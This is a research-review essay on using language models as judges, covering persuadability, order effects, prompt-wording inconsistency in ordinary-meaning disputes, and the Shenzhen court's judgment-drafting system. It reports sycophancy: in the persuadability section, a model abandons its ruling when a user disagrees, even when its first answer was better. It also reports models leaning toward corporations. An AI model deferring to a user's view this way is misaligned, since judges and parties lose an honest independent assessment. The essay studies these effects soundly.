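Courts have to hear both sides, and the hearing is pointless if nothing a party says can change the result. But judges are also supposed to reach their own view of the case, so that a party doesn't win merely by having the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis wanted to know where language models fall between never being swayed by argument and always agreeing with the better advocate.

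The study also used the five most recent split decisions of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and five from the Irish Supreme Court, in addition to the five US cases. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as advocates, each writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. In each trial, a judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, written by different advocates. The 20 judge set-ups, which included some models at both higher and lower reasoning settings, decided 24,000 trials in all.

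Each advocate was equally likely to represent either party, so each would win about half the time if the judge model ignored the quality of advocacy. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as how far an advocate's win rate is from one half. If two advocates meet in n trials and win m₁ and m₂ of them, persuadability equals |m₁ − m₂| / 2n. For example, if one wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, it is 50/200, or 0.25. It ranges from 0, when the two win equally often, to 0.5, when the same advocate always wins.

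Every judge model was persuadable to some extent. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won an average of about 58 to 71 percent of trials, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63 percent of the time before the least persuadable judge and over 90 percent before the most persuadable. GPT-5.1 was usually the strongest advocate and GPT-4o the weakest.

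These win rates understate how much a party's chances can depend on the advocates. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the strongest advocate beat the weakest 73 percent of the time. In an evenly balanced case, a party would therefore have a 73 percent chance of winning if the stronger advocate argued for her and a 27 percent chance if it argued against her. This 46-point gap is twice the persuadability, apart from rounding, and has nothing to do with the facts or the law. The contest was deliberately unequal, since GPT-4o was already old, but courts see unequal contests too, for example when a tenant without a lawyer faces a landlord's firm.

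### Independent judgment or guesswork

A low persuadability score can reflect either a strength or a disqualifying flaw in a judge model. The model may form its own view of the case and keep to it, or it may be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one, so that its rulings are close to random and each advocate wins about half the time.

Suttle and Lillis used a one-sided test to separate the two. They first had a model decide the case from the facts and the legal question alone. They then gave it the same material plus one argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the party it had ruled against. The table compares five of the judge models on this test and on the order test described below.

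| Judge model | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Ruling changed by a one-sided argument | Ruling changed by swapping the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro / 3.1 Pro | 67% | 7% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 11% | 18% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (chat) | 90% | 76% | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 63% | 82% | 58% |

(Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available by the time of the later tests, so Suttle and Lillis replaced it with 3.1 Pro.)

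GPT-5 nano has the lowest score in the first column, probably because two opposing arguments canceled each other out rather than because it judged independently. When it saw only one side, it changed its ruling in 82 percent of trials. It also clearly favored one party in only 8 of the 15 cases, compared with 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The large closed models changed their rulings much less often when they saw only one side, which suggests that their rulings reflected their own assessment of the cases.

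Suttle and Lillis's test can rule out models that guess, but it can't show that the others follow the law. They did not assess the quality of the rulings, and a model with a fixed mistaken preference, like GPT-4.1 in the car-accident case, would also resist persuasion.

In a second version of the one-sided test, which matters for judges who discuss a case with a model, the model also saw its own earlier ruling, and the opposing argument arrived as the user's reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its ruling in 55 percent of these trials, compared with 11 percent when it didn't see its earlier answer. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 17 to 11 percent when it saw its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude result to sycophancy, a learned tendency to agree with the user. They think that hearing two opposed parties largely removes it because there is no single user to agree with. But a judge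 who tells the model why she doubts its proposed ruling recreates the one-sided setting, and the model may adopt her view even when its first answer was better.

### The order of the briefs

The order in which the parties' briefs appear has no legal bearing on which side should win. Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order, and between 11 and 58 percent of rulings changed, depending on the judge model. GPT-5 nano had the highest rate, close to the rate of about half expected from deciding each ruling by coin toss. A minority of the judge models consistently favored one position in the order. For the rest, changes in both directions mostly canceled out, so a test that only counted how often the first party won would have missed them.

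Some of these changes would have happened even if the order of the briefs had stayed the same. Suttle and Lillis compared the changes with each model's consistency when it had no arguments to read, and concluded that the order itself had a substantial effect on almost all models. This comparison seems to understate how often answers vary between identical runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer in 92 percent of the runs without arguments. By the same arithmetic as in the landlord's case, two such runs would conflict about 15 percent of the time. That is more than the 11 percent that changed when the order did, so the order may have had no effect on Gemini.

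The conclusion is better supported for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its usual answer in 97 percent of runs. Ordinary instability would therefore explain at most about 6 of the 18 points, unless the arguments themselves made the model less stable. A cleaner test would repeat the full prompt unchanged and then repeat it with the order reversed.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* made that comparison with contract questions. The small open model Qwen-3.5-4B changed none of its 510 judgments when the researchers repeated the request unchanged, but it changed 83 (16 percent) when they listed the same questions in a different order. A model can therefore be perfectly stable across identical requests and still be affected by a legally irrelevant change. GPT-5.6 Terra changed 33 judgments when the request was repeated unchanged and 37 when the questions were reordered, so most of its apparent order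 effect could be ordinary instability.

### Better law or better writing

A judge that rules for the side with the better advocate is not at fault if that advocate found a legal point the other missed. To see how much such points mattered, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against itself. One version had a summary of the arguments lawyers made in the real case, and the other had only the facts and the legal question. The version with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, but by small margins, with win rates from 51 to 68 percent. Only one result was clearly better than chance, and the match-ups drew on the same 15 cases, so the eight wins are weaker evidence than they seem.

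Legal content therefore appears to have some effect. Yet the gap between the strongest and weakest advocates hardly narrowed when both had the real lawyers' arguments, so much of the stronger one's advantage probably came from how it selected, organized or phrased its points. Suttle and Lillis say they can't measure how much each factor contributed. They also found that the advocate's identity usually mattered most in the US cases and least in the Irish ones. They read this as weak evidence that legal content has an effect, assuming that models know more American law. With five cases per country, the difference could also come from the particular cases.

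Two law graduates then read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models had. But neither ranked GPT-4o lowest, although the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive, so the models seem to respond to something the graduates did not value. The graduates' choices are an unreliable benchmark, though, because the two agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance.

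The judge models also differed in whether they favored the side that made more arguments. All four Qwen set-ups did, while Gemini 3 Pro favored the side that made fewer. The side with more arguments won 59 percent of the time with one Qwen model and 43 percent with one Gemini set-up. A lawyer who knew which model a court used could add or drop arguments accordingly.

Nobody can yet say whether these models are more persuadable than judges, because Suttle and Lillis did not have senior lawyers or judges decide the same cases. They think that how much influence an advocate should have is ultimately a political question. Before adopting a model, a court could at least measure how much advocates influence it.

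### Different models, different answers

Two models may rule differently even if each is perfectly stable. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* summarizes the study with the widest gap between models, which looked at contract advice. The study collected 158,388 decisions from five models on whether a client should break a contract when a better deal comes along and damages would fully compensate the other side. Some legal scholars see nothing wrong with paying damages instead of performing, while others regard it as breaking a promise.

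GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 71.3 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent. All the models correctly calculated the price at which breaking the contract would be profitable, so arithmetic errors did not explain the difference. The models still disagreed when told to act as the client's attorney, which raised the rate by 24.4 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and lowered it by 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

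These figures describe the advice models gave the client about what to do, whereas a court would have to decide whether he broke the contract and how much he owes. Models that disagree about whether a client should keep his promise might well agree on the damages. Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, nevertheless argues that a court choosing a model is choosing among philosophies of contract. The study can't establish that, but the possibility is a good reason to test models on the court's own questions before picking one.

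Customer service offers a closer analogy to adjudication. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), models applied a written rule to conversations in which the customer's situation fell under an exception but the customer mentioned this only indirectly. Depending on the model, 43 to 92 percent of verdicts followed the literal reading. Most models were quite consistent when given the same request repeatedly, so run-to-run variation explained only part of the disagreement.

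Models don't always diverge this much. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) had models supply terms missing from a contract, and their answers converged across model families and prompts. People who did the same task disagreed much more. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had models grade essays from the Thai bar exam. The models agreed easily on the parts of the marking scheme with a definite answer and disagreed on those that required interpretation. A court could therefore expect the choice of model to matter most when it has to apply a standard that requires interpretation.

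### How much judges disagree

Judges also disagree a great deal, and a fair comparison has to include them. In a 2–1 decision, two judges picked at random from the panel disagree two times out of three, while two runs of a model with a 70–30 leaning disagree 42 percent of the time. But the figure for judges follows from using only split decisions and doesn't measure how often they disagree in their ordinary work. The car-accident experiment gives a better comparison. In one pair of its South Dakota versions, 6 of 23 federal judges applied Kansas law and 17 applied Nebraska law, so two of them picked at random would disagree about 40 percent of the time.

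Disagreement among judges also affects real sentences. National Law Review cites research on federal courts in 1986–87, before national sentencing guidelines, which found that the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months. A court that used one model for every case would remove that difference, but the model's own leaning would then affect all of them.

The law treats disagreement between judges very differently from chance in a single judge's rulings. James Shull, a Virginia judge, settled a hard custody dispute by tossing a coin, and the state's supreme court permanently removed him from the bench for this. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to Shull because chance plays a part in their rulings too. Chance is harder to detect in a model's ruling than in Shull's, where everyone could see that a coin toss was not a reason. The model gives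 plausible legal reasons for whichever party it names, and only a second run reveals that it could have named the other.

National Law Review adds that human inconsistency tends to follow patterns linked to factors such as a judge's politics or fatigue, while a model's looks random. Lawyers can sometimes anticipate a pattern or challenge it on appeal. But nobody knows how often a judge would contradict herself if she decided the same appeal 20 times, because she would remember her earlier answers.

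## Language models asked what the words of a law mean

Many American judges interpret a disputed word in a law or contract by asking how an ordinary reader would understand it. In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom, of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, suggested that language models could help. This task is narrower than ruling on a whole appeal, and researchers could check a model's answers against those of ordinary readers.

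### A trampoline and a one-minute robbery

James Snell, a landscaper, installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's backyard, and a lawsuit later accused him of doing it negligently. His insurer refused to defend him, and the trial judge agreed that the accident did not arise from "landscaping", according to the court's opinion in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (Branch, 2024). EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024) reproduces Judge Newsom's separate opinion, which describes how he approached the word. After hours of work, he had a clerk ask ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" Greenberg Traurig's *11th Circuit Concurrence Makes Modest Proposal* recounts that he found the reply more sensible than he had expected. He also asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping.

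The answers did not affect the result. JD Supra explains that Snell's insurance application was part of the policy, and in it he had denied building recreational equipment. The court could therefore rule for the insurer without defining "landscaping".

Newsom tried again three months later. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier across a shop counter, taken the money and left within about a minute, apparently without touching anyone. The federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Rosenbaum (2024), in *United States of America versus Joseph Deleon*, wrote for the court that precedent required the increase. Newsom agreed, but he thought the precedent had misread the phrase. He asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all now long out of date, for the phrase's ordinary meaning, ten times each. The answers varied in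 detail, which worried him at first, but he found a "common core" in all of them, that physical restraint required tangible force applied by a person's body or by an object.

A court still has to apply that definition to the robbery. ChatGPT's first answer mentioned "physical force or some kind of device", and a prosecutor could argue that a gun is a device. Several of Claude's answers included blocking someone's path. Newsom says he asks for a general meaning because he does the same with a dictionary, and he is open to a better question. But a gun held across a counter is a borderline case, like Hart's bicycle in the park, and 30 similar definitions do not settle it.

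### The case for asking a chatbot

The legal objective in both cases is the meaning that ordinary speakers of American English would give the words in context. This may differ from what the drafter privately intended, how a lawyer would read the term, or the reading that would produce a fair result. Newsom's ideal measure would be a survey of every living speaker of American English. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts suggesting a poll of 100 ordinary speakers, a more practical measure, at a Supreme Court hearing.

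A survey can't always settle a case. If respondents split 55 to 45, the survey would show that ordinary readers disagree, and the court would need some other ground for its decision. But a model's answer could still be checked against the survey result.

The argument for using a model to estimate that fact has three steps:

1. Models learn from an enormous range of ordinary writing. Newsom's examples run from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads.
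2. A model's answer to a question about a word therefore reflects how people ordinarily use it.
3. Courts may treat the answer as evidence of ordinary meaning, alongside dictionaries and other tools.

In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) had already made a similar case for contracts. They gave models the agreements from well-known court cases and argued that the output could help courts find ordinary meaning, measure ambiguity and fill gaps.

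### Whether the training text is a sample of ordinary usage

Brandon Waldon and co-authors argue in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It* that neither a model's training text, though enormous, nor its later tuning provides a representative sample of ordinary usage. Someone running a survey chooses respondents to represent a population, but developers collect whatever text is available and useful, so a person who posts online every hour contributes far more than one who never does. Tuning then pushes the model toward answers its developers want, and they don't choose those answers to match how the public uses a word like "landscaping".

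Purushothama and colleagues showed how much instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can change a model's answers. They gave models 138 insurance disputes. Llama-8B classified the loss as covered by the policy in 80 of them before tuning and in none afterward. Both versions had learned from the same original text, so ordinary usage in that text can't explain the change.

How people use a word also differs from what they say about it. The training text includes dictionaries, textbooks and online arguments about grammar, and Purushothama and colleagues think a model asked about meaning probably draws on them. A chatbot that agrees with the dictionary may therefore just be paraphrasing it. This weakens one of Newsom's reasons for confidence in the chatbots' answers in *Deleon*, which was that they fitted the dictionary definitions of "physically" and "restrained".

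Newsom's argument about phrases is better. He knew of no reputable dictionary that defines "physically restrained" as a whole, and the meaning of a phrase like "white noise" can't be worked out from its separate words. Models handle such phrases well, but that doesn't show that a model would set the limits of a phrase where ordinary speakers would, and those limits are usually what the parties dispute.

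### Nine ways to ask the same question

If a model's answers reflect ordinary usage, they should not depend on trivial changes to the question. Purushothama and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 and 14 open models, most of them small. All are now well out of date. The choice of models was partly deliberate, since Newsom's argument is based on the training text and not later refinements. The test used 138 insurance disputes from an earlier study led by Waldon, with policies written to imitate real ones. In each, the model had to say whether the policy covered a loss, given how ordinary English speakers would understand a key term.

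The researchers asked about each dispute in nine ways. In one illustration, based on Snell's case, a contractor called John installs the trampoline. The wordings included:

- whether John is covered, "yes or no";
- whether John is covered, "no or yes";
- whether John is *not* covered;
- whether the model disagrees with the statement that John is covered;
- a choice between option A (covered) and option B (not covered), and the same choice with the options swapped.

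Someone who thinks John is covered should say yes to some of these wordings and no to others, and the result for John should stay the same. The 15 models and 138 disputes made 2,070 combinations, and all nine wordings produced the same result in only nine of those combinations.

In one dispute, Steve's policy covers his car's accessories while they are in or on the car, and a minor accident damages the GPS unit inside. Given the plain yes-or-no question, the tuned version of Llama-1B classified Steve as covered, as it did every other policyholder. Its answer reversed to not covered for at least three of the eight other wordings.

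The likely reason is that Llama-1B tends to answer "yes". A model that always answered "yes" and always picked option A would find Steve covered in five wordings and not covered in four, because "yes" sometimes means that he is not covered. Llama-1B's results split exactly 5–4 in 129 of the 138 disputes, so its ruling on Steve seems to have depended on the form of the question and hardly at all on the GPS.

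Larger models did better, but their answers still depended on how the question was worded. The tuned Llama-70B was asked whether it agreed that the policyholder was covered, and then whether it agreed that he was *not* covered. The share of disputes in which it found coverage differed by 46 percentage points between the two questions, so the choice of question would have changed the result for at least 60 of the 138 policyholders. GPT-4 gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only five disputes, although at least seven of the nine agreed in 125 of the 138 (91 percent).

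The figure of nine in 2,070 somewhat exaggerates the problem for a judge, who would probably ask the plain question. Some of the wordings, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered, are hard for people too. We can't compare the models' consistency with people's, because the human respondents in the earlier study did not answer all nine versions. But double negatives explain only part of the result. When Purushothama and colleagues left out the four wordings that caused the most trouble, the answers to the other five still agreed in only 33 percent of cases.

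Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* tested rewording on a larger scale but with fewer disputes. He took five contract scenarios from Arbel and Hoffman's work and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. The models' judgments changed considerably with the phrasing. They also depended on which model he used and on how he extracted its judgment, which can be done by reading the text a model writes or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. Purushothama and colleagues note that some of Choi's paraphrases changed the wording substantially. Some of the changes in judgment may therefore have been proper responses to a different question. That explanation is much less plausible for the nine versions that Purushothama and colleagues used.

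Purushothama and colleagues also found wide disagreement between models. On the plain question, models found coverage in anywhere from none to all of the 138 disputes. GPT-4 found it in 77, while most of the human respondents found it in 84.

### Agreement with ordinary readers

A model could give the same answer to every wording and still misjudge what ordinary readers think. Purushothama and colleagues checked for this using human answers to the 138 disputes, each judged by about 30 people from a pool of more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States. They compared the share of people who found coverage with the probability that each model gave to that answer. They report R², the proportion of the variation in people's answers that the model's probabilities account for, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none.

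Even with its best wording, GPT-4 reached a correlation with human judgments of only 0.60, and the tuned Llama-70B reached 0.52. No other model exceeded 0.27. An earlier abstract of the study, in *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), described even the best models as weak predictors of human judgments, while the 2026 paper describes the best correlations as moderate.

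GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority's view in 83 percent of disputes, while a program that always found coverage would have scored 61 percent. The 83 percent slightly overstates GPT-4's accuracy, because the researchers used the human answers to choose the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered". But the human benchmark is imprecise, since a sample of 30 people has a margin of error of up to about 18 percentage points. In a close dispute, the majority could easily have gone the other way with different respondents, so some of GPT-4's apparent errors may not be errors.

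One that probably was involves Belinda, an artist whose policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures, and the tub cracks. Only 17 percent of people thought the policy covered the damage, presumably because paint is not water, but GPT-4 strongly favored coverage. The prompt may have contributed, because Purushothama and colleagues had added an instruction to the original scenario to consider how people would understand "internal source", and a bathtub plausibly is one. A judge who asked a chatbot about the wrong word could get a similarly misleading answer.

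Eric Martínez drew a more hopeful conclusion from similar numbers. He used real American cases about ordinary meaning and found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78 percent of items, or 83 percent when the laypeople had a clear majority view. He argues that models can track that consensus at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to use a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong. Martínez's comparison is the right one for a court choosing between a model and an unaided judge. But if judges are also poor at guessing what ordinary readers think, that is at least as good a reason to survey ordinary readers as to use a model.

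In a follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues describe, Petersen and co-authors collected new human answers and tested a better model, GPT-5. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording, but its answers still didn't match people's well. More capable models might not close that gap, since a model that reads an insurance policy more like an expert could give answers further from an ordinary reader's.

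Studies are more encouraging about whether models can reproduce broad patterns in what people consider "reasonable", another word that many legal tests depend on. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports that models reproduced the direction of several patterns in lay judgment, even where these conflict with legal doctrine, but often exaggerated or understated their size. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions and found broad agreement, but the models' answers varied less and appeared to favor governments and corporations. Favoring corporations would be a serious flaw in insurance disputes, where one side is normally a company.

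### The critics and their replies

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein identify two problems with asking language models what a law means. The "reliability gap" is that small changes to a prompt or a setting can reverse the answer. The "epistemic gap" is that nobody has shown that the answers measure meaning at all. They compare this to estimating the temperature of the sun by surveying people who buy breakfast cereal. Even a well-designed survey would measure only what shoppers believe about the sun.

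Grimmelmann and colleagues also object that supporters treat persuasive text as evidence of sound reasoning. People accept a judge's opinion partly because it shows that someone worked from the legal materials to the result, but a model can produce the same kind of text without that work. Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen, in *Against AI jurisprudence* (2025), question Newsom's assumptions about the training data. They also warn of "prompt shopping", in which a lawyer or judge keeps rewording a question until the model gives the answer they want.

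Newsom had anticipated some of this. He wants models only to supplement dictionaries and other tools, and in *Deleon* he used three models and published his prompt and all 30 answers. He also argues that some variation is good, because a survey of real people would produce varied answers too. This argument seems weak, because a chatbot's answers vary by chance and not because people disagree. If 30 percent of Americans would call Deleon's threat physical restraint, a chatbot wouldn't necessarily give that answer 30 percent of the time. Repeating one question also can't show whether a different wording would have changed the common core of the answers.

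In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman propose that the parties, rather than the judge, submit model outputs as evidence. Whoever offers an output would have to disclose the model, its version, the prompt, the settings and whether it had web access. The other side could then run a competing query, and the judge could ask for tests with different prompts or appoint a neutral expert. This is fairer than having the judge query a model in chambers, which the losing party may discover only from the decision. But disclosing the final prompt doesn't reveal how many others a lawyer tried first, so a court would need a record of those too.

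Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that using a panel of models makes a result easier to repeat and contest but does not verify it independently, because the models' errors are strongly correlated.

Their most substantial reply is to the objection that interpretation has no ground truth. They took real contracts, hid a negotiated term in each, and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing, and experienced lawyers were right 59 percent of the time. Language models were right 88 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell to about 60 percent when the parties had chosen an unusual term, which was still better than any group of people.

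This answers the objection for that task, because the hidden term provides a correct answer to check against. It does less to support Newsom's proposal, because the experiment measures how well a reader can work out what the parties agreed, while ordinary meaning is how the public would understand the words. Since lay readers missed about half of the hidden terms, a model that found 88 percent of them must often have disagreed with lay readers. The result is a good reason to consider models when a contract has a gap, but it gives little support for trusting them on what "physically restrained" means to the public.

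### What a sound validation would require

Before relying on a model for ordinary meaning, a court would need to compare its answers with people's. Engel and McAdams, in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, made this comparison for "vehicle", the word in Hart's example. A survey had asked more than 2,800 English speakers whether a bus, a bicycle, a skateboard and other objects count as vehicles. Engel and McAdams put the same questions to GPT-3.5, running each prompt 100 times to get a distribution of answers they could compare with the spread of human opinion. They tried several kinds of prompt and kept the one that matched people best. That is a sensible way to develop a prompt, but the prompt's accuracy then has to be tested on words that weren't used to choose it.

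The court would also need a fixed procedure. Someone would have to choose the model version, the settings and a set of equivalent wordings before seeing any answer in the case, and then report every result. If the wordings produced different results, the court could treat the model as having no answer. Each new model version would need to be validated again, since tuning alone can turn 80 findings of coverage into none. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, also use Newsom's two cases to argue that an interface's design affects how judges rely on its output.

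Finally, the court would need an error rate with its margin of uncertainty. If a model scores 83 percent on 138 disputes, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 76 to 89 percent, and that range applies only to disputes like those 138. The court should also know which side the errors favor, because the 17 percent of disputes the model gets wrong could all be ones that policyholders should have won.

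For a single important case, it may be simpler to ask people directly. Grimmelman and colleagues point to trademark disputes, where surveys are already established evidence. Roberts's poll of 100 speakers would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to settle any question on which ordinary readers mostly agree. A model would be more useful when a court wants to know how readers understood a word in an old statute when the legislature enacted it. Engel and McAdams asked GPT about meaning in the 1950s, but nobody can now survey readers from that decade to check the answers.

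## The system that drafts judgments in Shenzhen

Courts in the Chinese city of Shenzhen have built a language model into almost every stage of a case. Its main job is to write the reasons for the judgment. Those reasons should show that the statutes, applied to the proven facts, lead to the result. But the judge chooses the result before the system starts writing, so the system only has to write reasons that support it.

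### From the case file to the draft

Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) calls it arguably the first systematic use of a language model by any court to generate judicial opinions. According to an interview with Liu in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？*, 2026), he visited about twenty local judges and developers between July and November 2024 and has kept in touch with them. His conversations with them are good evidence of how judges use the system, but they can't establish whether the resulting judgments are right.

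The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court began the project with a Chinese AI company in 2023 and assigned 11 judges to it full time. The system went live on June 28, 2024. It first covered civil and commercial cases and now covers criminal and administrative ones too.

The developers further trained a leading Chinese language model on all current national statutes, administrative regulations and judicial interpretations, along with published judgments, legal scholarship and answers from a legal question-and-answer service. At launch, the training data contained about two trillion Chinese characters, and the model was about the size of GPT-3.5. The developers have upgraded it several times since.

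The system also searches a legal database and gives the model the provisions it finds, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Liu thinks this makes the risk of invented citations very low. He adds that Chinese judgments can't cite earlier rulings in their reasons, so the system mainly has to find statutes. But it could still cite a real statute that is the wrong one for the case.

The system has three main functions:

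1. It summarizes the facts from the complaint, the defense and the evidence, and identifies the issues in dispute.
2. It suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing, which the court thinks is most useful for less experienced judges.
3. It writes the reasons section of the judgment.

Many judges resisted the system at first, but Liu says most came to use it often. A senior judge who handles complicated company cases told him that even with full notes he might overlook a detail, whereas the AI does not forget. Judges who handle small-loan disputes had little use for it, because those cases need little reasoning. Judges disagreed about whether it helps with the most complex cases.

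By June 2026, the system had assisted with more than 600,000 cases, though that total doesn't separate cases in which it drafted reasons from those in which it did something simpler. The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, has added the system to the national case-handling platform. Twenty-three courts are testing it before a planned national rollout.

### The judge decides and the model explains

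Liu and Li found that the judge first reaches a preliminary decision, the model then writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them into the final judgment. They expect this pattern to last however good the technology becomes, because judges remain accountable for the result.

Suppose that Lin leaves her shop three months early and her landlord, Zhao, keeps the deposit of 30,000 yuan, as the lease allows when a tenant leaves early. The judge's preliminary decision is for Zhao, but she has overlooked a message in the file in which he agreed to let Lin leave early and promised to return the money. The model can then quote the lease, cite a real statute on keeping contracts and explain how Lin broke hers. Every sentence of the draft could be accurate even though the result is wrong. If the judge had decided for Lin, the model could have written an equally fluent draft based on Zhao's promise.

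Liu says in HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025) that "it's pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want". A convincing draft is evidence for a result only if the model would have had more trouble defending the opposite one. If judges' preliminary decisions are right in 90 of 100 cases and the model writes convincing reasons for all 100, a convincing draft leaves a judge's chance of being right at 90 percent. If the model could convincingly defend all 90 right decisions but only five of the ten wrong ones, a convincing draft would raise that chance to 90 in 95, or about 95 percent. A model that writes better could probably defend more of the wrong decisions, which would make its drafts less informative. The contradictory but well-reasoned answers in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment suggest that models can already defend opposite results well.

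The other two functions are more likely to prevent a mistake because they operate before the judge decides. In Lin's case, a good list of disputed issues would include whether Zhao had agreed to her departure. But if the summary left out his message, the judge could make a mistake and later ask the model to defend it. Her preliminary decision therefore depends partly on the system. In 2026, the court also added an agent that answers judges' questions from the case file. If a judge asks it who should win before deciding for herself, she reverses the sequence that Liu and Li documented. Yicai reports that some people within the courts already worry that drafting tools could go beyond assisting judges and influence their decisions.

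### Whether the drafts entrench mistakes

Drawing on behavioral research, Liu and Li suspect that the sequence can amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believes. Liu calls this an "echo of bias". The model selects information that supports the preliminary decision and organizes it into a clear argument, which makes the judge more confident. She also loses a chance to change her mind, because she might have noticed a faulty step if she had written the reasons herself.

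Liu and Li ran an experiment with real judges and found mixed evidence. Liu told Yicai in 2026 that the hypothesis still lacked sufficient support and was more of a researcher's worry. The effect could even be the opposite, because a judge might find it easier to criticize a draft someone else wrote, or might use the time she saves to reread the evidence.

A more decisive test would use cases with a clear answer under the statute. Researchers would enter the correct preliminary decision in half of them and a wrong one in the other half, then record whether the system objected, hedged or simply wrote the reasons. In a second stage, they would give judges a wrong preliminary decision and randomly assign them either to write their own reasons for it or to revise the system's draft. If fewer of the judges who revised the draft corrected the decision, the hypothesis would be right, at least for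 those cases.

Without the correct decisions, a test could not measure false alarms. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 preliminary decisions are wrong, and the system objects to 80 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones. It would raise 40 justified objections and 95 unjustified ones. About 70 percent of its objections would be mistaken, and busy judges might learn to ignore all of them.

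No published study appears to have run the first stage on the Shenzhen system. In most related research, models decide cases themselves. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, propose a way to measure how fair models are as judges. Xie, He and colleagues, in *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, had models decide Chinese labor disputes. The models' decisions differed from the real rulings, and differed more when the prompt included public opinion from social media. The closest evidence may be the sycophancy that Suttle and Lillis found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that so often gives up its own ruling seems unlikely to resist a judge who has told it the result. But not every model they tested behaved this way, and nobody has reported a similar test of the Shenzhen model.

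### Faster judgments and correct judgments

The published results concern speed and volume. China Daily (2025) reports that the system cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* reports the court's announcement that judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before.

It is hard to tell how much of the increase the system caused. The system was already running for half of 2024, and the number of cases per judge also depends on how many people sue and how many judges the court employs. AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* compares the 744 cases with a national average of 354 in 2024, but Shenzhen's judges were already handling 495 cases each that year, about 40 percent above that average.

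An experiment in Pakistan shows how a court system could get better evidence. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first received an AI assistant and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant and general training on law and technology, and the third received only the general training. Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 6.3 percent, far below the 50 percent the Shenzhen court announced.

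Mehmood and colleagues also looked for a loss of quality and found none. Appeal rates fell slightly, and the quality of the writing rose slightly, as scored by a language model whose ratings they had checked against experts'. Neither directly measures adherence to the law. A losing party may decide not to appeal because the judgment reads well, even if it is wrong. The training also steered judges toward using the assistant to improve and summarize text and away from using it to generate whole documents, so the trial is weak evidence about a system whose core function is to draft the reasons.

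Reversal rates would be more informative. The Shenzhen court could compare how often higher judges overturn judgments with AI-drafted reasons and similar judgments without them. This comparison would still be imperfect, because the district courts and the intermediate court that hears their appeals both use the system. An appeal judge inclined to uphold a mistaken ruling can ask the same system for supporting reasons.

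Blind review would avoid that problem. Experts would assess a random sample of cases without knowing which judgments the system had helped to draft. They would need the whole file, because a reviewer who read only the reasons in Lin's case would not learn about Zhao's message. Liu is already studying whether people can tell AI-written judgments from those written by judges, and how this affects their trust. That study concerns whether people accept such judgments and will not establish whether the judgments are right.

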